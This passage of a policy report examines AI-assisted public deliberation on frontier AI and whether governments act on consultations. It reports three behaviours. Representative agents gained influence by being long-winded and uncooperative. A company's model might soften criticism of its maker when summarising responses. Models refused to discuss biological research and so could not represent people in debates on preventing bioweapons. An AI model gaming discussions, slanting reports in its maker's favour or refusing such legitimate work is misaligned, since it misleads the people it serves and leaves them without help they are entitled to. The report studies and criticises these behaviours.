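Critics doubt whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choice of what to maximise already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust.

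For frontier AI, a more practical worry is that the most endorsed statement may be the least committal. Tessler and colleagues found that statements produced for groups of five were informative, but they warn in their 2026 paper that larger groups might get short, bland ones. They also point out that nobody can easily check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflects them or includes views the model made up. They propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, producing a statement for each group, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Participants could inspect every level, though a rare argument would have to survive three rounds of compromise.

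The predicted votes are another weak point. If the second model wrongly predicts someone's votes from their paragraph, that person's preferences count for less in step 4. Tessler and colleagues note that these errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief about AI may end up agreeing on it. But participants do write reasons and respond to a text that contains other people's views, which neither a comment page nor Polis requires. Of the uses of AI with solid experimental evidence, drafting group statements does the most to make input considered. It would do more if participants first read a balanced briefing and the organiser published the rejected drafts alongside the winning one.

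### Agents that argue for people

Even with an AI mediator, participants must read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) gives this limit on human attention as the reason for letting AI agents deliberate in people's place.

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea with 746 Americans recruited through Prolific, who each took part in three processes in random order. In each process, participants divided an AI safety budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

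| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | An agent interviewed the person, then argued for them against other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Even in the direct discussion, the other discussants were AI agents, so the 7.6 rating is for talking with agents, not with other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among humans. They rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair. Some felt that their agent had spoken for them accurately, while one said theirs had been "steamrolled".

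Before this experiment, the researchers had run 5,947 discussions in which the people represented were simulated too. They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one a simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − (sum of the differences between the two budgets) / 2

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gives each priority 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Agents achieved a closer match when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gaining the most and Mistral Large the least.

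These effects don't depend on the quality of anyone's reasons, and they would give participants an incentive to make their agents long-winded and stubborn. If everyone did this, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would get worse. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

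Model refusals are another problem, particularly for consultations on frontier AI. The researchers lost 53 simulated discussions because models refused to discuss biological research. A safeguard against helping with weapons could therefore stop a model from representing someone in a debate on how to prevent those weapons.

Anthis and colleagues see a possible advantage in letting agents discuss information that companies and governments cannot release, such as the results of a weapons test. The experiment included no secret information. If it had, participants could not have known which facts changed their agent's position, or whether those facts would have changed their own minds.

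AI agents that represent people mainly increase the amount of input. An agent can use one interview with a person to argue in a hundred discussions, but the person has not considered the objections raised there. The agent could instead bring the strongest objection back to the person and ask for a reply, which would take more of the person's time but produce something closer to considered input.

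### Helping the losing side accept a decision

A consultation can also affect whether people accept an outcome they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI could help. An AI interviewer talked to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work policies, including the minimum wage. A model then predicted how far each person would support a proposal and placed everyone on a map. Users could click on a figure to hear that person describe a relevant experience in their own voice, and they had to open three profiles with contrasting views.

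In a randomised experiment, 181 people voted on proposals and then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and thought they understood other people better. They were not consistently more willing to engage with opponents, partly because the map sometimes made divisions more obvious.

The method could help after a close decision on frontier AI. For example, a patient waiting for a new drug could hear why others wanted to delay the model that might find it. But the decisions in the experiment did not affect participants' pay or jobs, and people may react differently when they have something to lose. Greater acceptance is also not always good. If a ministry had already decided, moving stories could make people accept a decision they had no chance of changing.

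### When AI companies' models summarise views on AI companies

Canada's consultation on AI strategy included questions about regulating AI companies, and models from four such companies sorted the answers. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of one of them, Cohere, sat on the task force that advised the government on the strategy. ISED put the task force's 32 reports through the same process, so a Cohere model helped analyse recommendations that included Pineau's.

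Nothing shows that this distorted the results. But a model's summaries could be biased towards its maker without anyone intending it, for instance by describing a demand to halt AI development as "calls for a cautious approach". BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argues that the method undermines the strategy's aim of building public trust in AI. That objection holds even if every summary was accurate, because people who distrust AI companies have little reason to trust those companies' software to report their complaints.

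Using four models protects somewhat against one company's bias, since Google has no obvious reason to soften criticism of OpenAI. It protects much less against an interest that all the developers share, such as avoiding strict liability for harm. Human review helps only if reviewers read the original responses before they see the models' labels.

None of the bias tests described above covered how a model handles criticism of the company that made it. The Incubator for AI checked whether Consult was less accurate for disabled people, the Department for Transport compared demographic groups, and Tessler and colleagues looked for political slant.

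Before a consultation on frontier AI, a government could test whether a company's model softens criticism of that company. Staff would take a few hundred responses that criticise the company by name, make copies that name an invented company instead, and have the model summarise both sets. If the criticism came out milder in the summary of the originals, they would know not to use that model. They could also have people who had not seen any AI summary write one from a random sample of responses, then publish the human and AI summaries side by side with the prompts and the raw responses.

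## Do governments act on what participants tell them?

It is hard to judge whether a consultation influenced a government, because nobody can directly observe what the government would have done without it. A ministry can summarise 10,000 responses accurately and then ignore them. It can also adopt a policy that most of the responses supported but that it had settled on months earlier.

### Tracing a recommendation into a decision

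The most convincing evidence that a government acted on what participants said combines a recommendation that was new to officials, a later decision that matches it, and a record showing that officials made the decision because of the recommendation. The record might be a dated draft with the change marked, or a minister's written reasons.

A match alone proves little. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assembly makes 20 recommendations on a frontier AI bill and the government adopts 15. The minister announces that the government has accepted 75 percent of what the public asked for. But 12 of the 15 were in a draft that civil servants wrote before the assembly met. The rate for new recommendations is:

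(adopted − already planned) / (all recommendations − already planned) = (15 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 38 percent

Even the other three could have a cause other than the assembly. If an AI-assisted cyberattack happened in the same month, the minister might have wanted faster incident reports anyway. The formula can also understate influence, because public support may have stopped a nervous minister from dropping some of the 12.

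In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) treats traceable outcomes as a requirement of deliberation and suggests that AI could compare participants' recommendations with later laws. Software could find matches quickly, but it could not show which ones the consultation caused. Weinberg also suggests an auditable record of how officials weighed or discarded each contribution. This would help more, but only if officials kept the record while deciding rather than writing it afterwards.

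### The American report on open model weights

The 2024 US consultation on open model weights covered a topic close to frontier AI risk. NTIA, the organiser, promised in its notice to use the comments for a report to the president. In that report, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models.

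NTIA's advice matched the views of most commenters, who favoured openness. But NTIA may already have been leaning that way. In December 2023, two months before the comment period opened, its head, Alan Davidson, said the review would seek to "maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms".

Aaronson found only one occasion when NTIA acknowledged what commenters had told it. In his speech of 21 March, Davidson said the agency had learned to focus on "marginal" risk, the danger that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. Aaronson later arranged to talk to NTIA's staff about the consultation, but the agency cancelled. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that NTIA did not show how the comments influenced its report.

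That criticism is fair for the recommendations but too harsh for the analysis behind them. NTIA built its whole assessment around marginal risk and wrote that commenters generally agreed with this approach. This and Davidson's remark are reasonable evidence that the comments at least strengthened the idea. They probably did not originate it, because NTIA also cites academic work making the same case. NTIA also recommended measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, but it had already asked about the lag in its own notice. The clearest sign of influence from a comment is the warning about Evo, the DNA-designing model, because NTIA quotes the comment beside its discussion of biological tools.

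NTIA accepted two of MIRI's main claims, that users can remove a model's safeguards and that developers cannot take back weights they have released. It also conceded that evidence for a restriction might emerge only after a dangerous model had been released. It still judged the evidence too weak to justify restrictions, and argued that a ban would make the models harder to study. NTIA did not set out which proposals it had rejected and why, so readers have to piece its reasoning together. It dealt with loss of control mainly in an endnote, where it wrote that AI agents were at too early a stage for a deeper discussion.

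Influencing the report did not guarantee influence on policy. President Trump revoked the order behind the consultation in January 2025, six months after NTIA published the report.

### Colombia's six days and Australia's five months

Colombia and Australia consulted the public on AI in general. Colombia left three full working days between closing comments on its roadmap and publishing the final version. In that version, the science ministry wrote that citizens' feedback had "improved" the text and added proposals for new "innovation paths". When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details, the ministry replied by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the roadmap's objectives, priorities and account of the main problems.

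Aaronson and Moreno object that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The speed is suspicious but does not prove that the ministry ignored the comments, because a small team could read 73 replies in three days. The ministry could have shown how it used them by publishing a list of changes with the comment behind each one.

Australia took more than five months and produced a better record. In January 2024 its industry department published an interim response that described what people had said and linked their concerns to specific measures. For example, some submissions had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design "guardrails" for AI and promised to explore a permanent advisory body. It also responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia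 and an anonymous individual, among others.

Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless rate all three countries the same. They credit each government with acknowledging the comments but call none of them "responsive" because, in their view, none really changed its policies. This understates the difference between Australia and the other two, since they report that Australian officials explained how feedback led to the expert group. But the group was a modest result, because it worked only until 30 September 2024 and the government might have appointed one without being asked.

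France sought comments before the international AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025, and planned to use them to shape "concrete deliverables". Aaronson found no evidence that the comments influenced the agenda or the outcome.

### What the AI Action Plan took up

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the comment period closed. IAPP compared the plan with organisations' submissions. The plan has no legal force, though the president signed three orders alongside it that bind federal agencies.

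| What commenters asked for | What the plan did |
|---|---|
| Protection of copyright (nearly all individuals and many organisations) | Did not mention copyright |
| AI education and retraining (many organisations) | Included both |
| More data centres and a stronger power grid (many organisations) | Included both, with faster permits and looser environmental rules |
| A national privacy law (many organisations) | Left it out |
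| Rules for high-risk uses of AI (many organisations) | Set no such rules, but called for some new standards work |
| Action against "woke AI" (a few organisations) | Made it a top priority, with its own executive order |

The individual commenters got almost nothing on their main concern, copyright. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. The government therefore seems to have heard the complaint and disagreed with it, but it did not answer the commenters in the plan.

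Organisations did better, but the matches are weak evidence that their comments had an effect. The administration was already promoting investment in energy and data centres, and it had issued orders on AI education before the plan appeared. Large companies can also talk to officials directly, so a company may get what it wants without anyone reading its submission.

Even deciding whether the plan matches the comments is difficult. IAPP treats the plan's pressure on states with strict AI laws as a departure from the comments' main themes. But Carvão and colleagues, who finished their analysis a month before the plan came out, had identified overriding state laws as a priority for the technology industry. Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when handing out certain funds, which falls short of overriding them. This might count as a new idea if the plan is compared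 with the comments of all organisations, but it gave technology companies part of what they wanted.

The plan directed a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier AI models for national security risks. This matches Anthropic's proposal, but NTIA's 2024 report shows that the centre's predecessor already planned to test leading models. The plan left out the compulsory tests that Anthropic had also suggested.

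### Taiwan and Belgium after the discussions ended

The aftermath of Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber is better documented than most. The companies made concessions, and the government promised to ratify the points of consensus. Later in 2016, Taiwan introduced a new category of taxi that takes bookings through apps. The category fits both Uber's offer to register drivers and the taxi companies' wish for more flexible service. The consultation did not resolve the harder question of whether drivers could use private cars without a taxi licence. Taiwan increased its fines, and Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 before returning with licensed rental firms.

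The effect of Taiwan's 2024 deliberation about false information is harder to isolate. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said the deliberation helped produce an anti-fraud law, passed that July, that makes large advertising platforms verify who is paying for advertisements. The timing is consistent with this, but Taiwan had already amended its investment law in 2023 to make platforms disclose who paid for investment advertisements, so the basic idea was older than the deliberation. Participants may have given ministers the confidence to extend it.

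Belgium's AI panel was unlikely to lead to government action that could be traced back to it. Its organisers asked participants for a broad vision of AI in Europe and presented the outcome on 25 May 2024, 15 days before a general election. The prime minister resigned after the election, and Belgium's turn chairing the Council of the EU ended on 30 June. By then the politicians who had commissioned the panel could do little more than pass on its messages. An organiser who wants a government to act should check the electoral calendar before choosing a date.

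### France's promise to act "without filter"

France's climate convention is the best-documented test of a government's promise to act on an assembly's advice, though it was not about AI. President Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to put their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations.

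The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Lawyers helped them write many of these in legal language, so outsiders could compare the wording with the government's bill. Macron accepted 146 within days. He rejected a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble.

Macron accepted 98 percent of the members' proposals in principle. In March 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10 percent unchanged. Many others survived in a weaker form. For instance, members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Counting such weakened proposals as adopted gives a far higher rate than counting them as rejected.

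Counts of this kind also weight minor and major measures equally. Members had designed their proposals as a package to meet the 40 percent target, so a government could adopt most of them and still miss the target by dropping the few that would cut emissions most. When members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

The convention still influenced the government's 2021 climate law. The government presented the law as a response to the members' work, and parts of it can be traced to their written proposals. Macron's mistake was to promise more than he controlled. He could send a text to parliament unchanged, but he could not stop parliament from amending it. In practice, ministers had weakened many proposals before parliament saw them.

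### What the public expects

Most people surveyed by the OECD did not expect governments to act on consultations. Its *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey in 33 countries, most of them wealthy democracies. On average, 32 percent thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and 39 percent thought that taking part in one had a moderate or significant influence on what government does. For voting, the latter figure was 68 percent.

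Only 8 percent of respondents had taken part in a consultation in the previous year, so most were judging the process without recent experience of it. Their answers measure its reputation rather than what governments did with the comments.

When asked what keeps them from having a say, 40 percent of people chose the answer that elected officials "do not care" about what people like them want. This was the most common answer; 21 percent chose lack of time. Simpler forms and better publicity would not address the most common complaint. People also doubt that governments will resist pressure from companies, which matters for a consultation on AI. According to OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 32 percent thought their government would be likely to refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society. In the 17 surveyed countries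 with comparable figures, the share who thought a government would change a policy that most people opposed rose by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, which is mildly encouraging.

OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among people who do not. This does not prove that listening creates trust, because people who already trust a government may be more likely to believe it listens.

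The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* attributes the limited impact of many consultations to a lack of political will, missing feedback and one-off events with no link to normal decision-making. Some agencies consult only to satisfy a legal requirement. The OECD adds that AI tools cannot repair the disconnect between participation and decisions. A ministry that uses AI to sort comments faster may still be unwilling to act on them.

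### Commitments that make advice harder to ignore

A government can tie its hands to some extent before it asks the public anything.

| Commitment | How it raises influence | How a government can still avoid acting |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision | Participants know what their advice is for, and outsiders know where to look for its effects | Choose a minor decision, or postpone it |
| A deadline for replying | Officials cannot wait until the public has lost interest | Reply on time with vague promises, or miss the deadline |
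| A duty to answer each recommendation | Officials must give a reason for every refusal | Say "accepted in principle" and do nothing |
| A standing body | Somebody has the job of checking progress after the participants go home | Starve it of money or ignore its reports |

Ireland combined several of these commitments in its constitutional convention, which ran from 2012 to 2014. The government promised to answer each recommendation within four months and, if it accepted a change to the constitution, to say when it would hold a referendum. The convention backed same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in 2015. Some politicians already wanted this change, so the convention was not solely responsible for it, but the promise gave them a timetable. The government answered several of the later reports well after the deadline and faced no consequences.

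Since 2019, the German-speaking community in eastern Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council, drawn by lot, which chooses subjects for assemblies and follows up their recommendations. Politicians who reject a recommendation have to explain why. The community has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, so its experience is only a rough guide to how such a council would work in a large country with powerful AI companies.

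The duty to answer each recommendation makes influence more visible than any of the other three commitments, because it produces the written reasons that are missing in the American and Colombian cases. It works best when the consultation is about a specific decision. A reply to "Europe must strike a balance on AI" can be as vague as the recommendation, but a regulator that has asked how long to delay a model after an unclear weapons test has to give a number or explain why it will not. Governments could add an easy fifth commitment, which is to publish their own draft before the consultation starts. Anyone could then see which recommendations were new and what changed in the draft.

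### The case against binding governments

Some supporters of assemblies want to oblige governments to do what the members decide. The main objection is that voters couldn't hold 100 people who met for three weekends accountable for a bad decision, whereas they can remove a minister who lets a dangerous model onto the market. The losing side could also reasonably ask why a randomly selected group should overrule an elected government, especially after a close vote in a group of 40, where the result could have depended on who happened to be drawn.

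People would also have more reason to manipulate an assembly if its decisions were binding. The Belgian organisers changed the choice of experts before the last weekend, but this mattered less because the panel could only advise. If an assembly's vote decided whether a company could release its next model, whoever picked the experts would hold some of the power of a legislature, and the company would have a strong reason to influence who was picked.

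A recommendation may also be hard to carry out because it conflicts with a court ruling or another country's rules, or costs money that parliament has not approved. On frontier AI, the government may hold secret test results that the members never saw. France's constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament.

Supporters can reply that elected politicians are exposed to lobbying too, and that advice without force is easy to discard, as the French members found. That is a good argument against purely voluntary follow-up, but it does not require handing over the decision. A parliament could bind itself to hold a public vote on each recommendation within a set time. Its members could still reject a proposal to block models that fail a weapons test, but they would have to do so by name, and voters could hold it against them at the next election.
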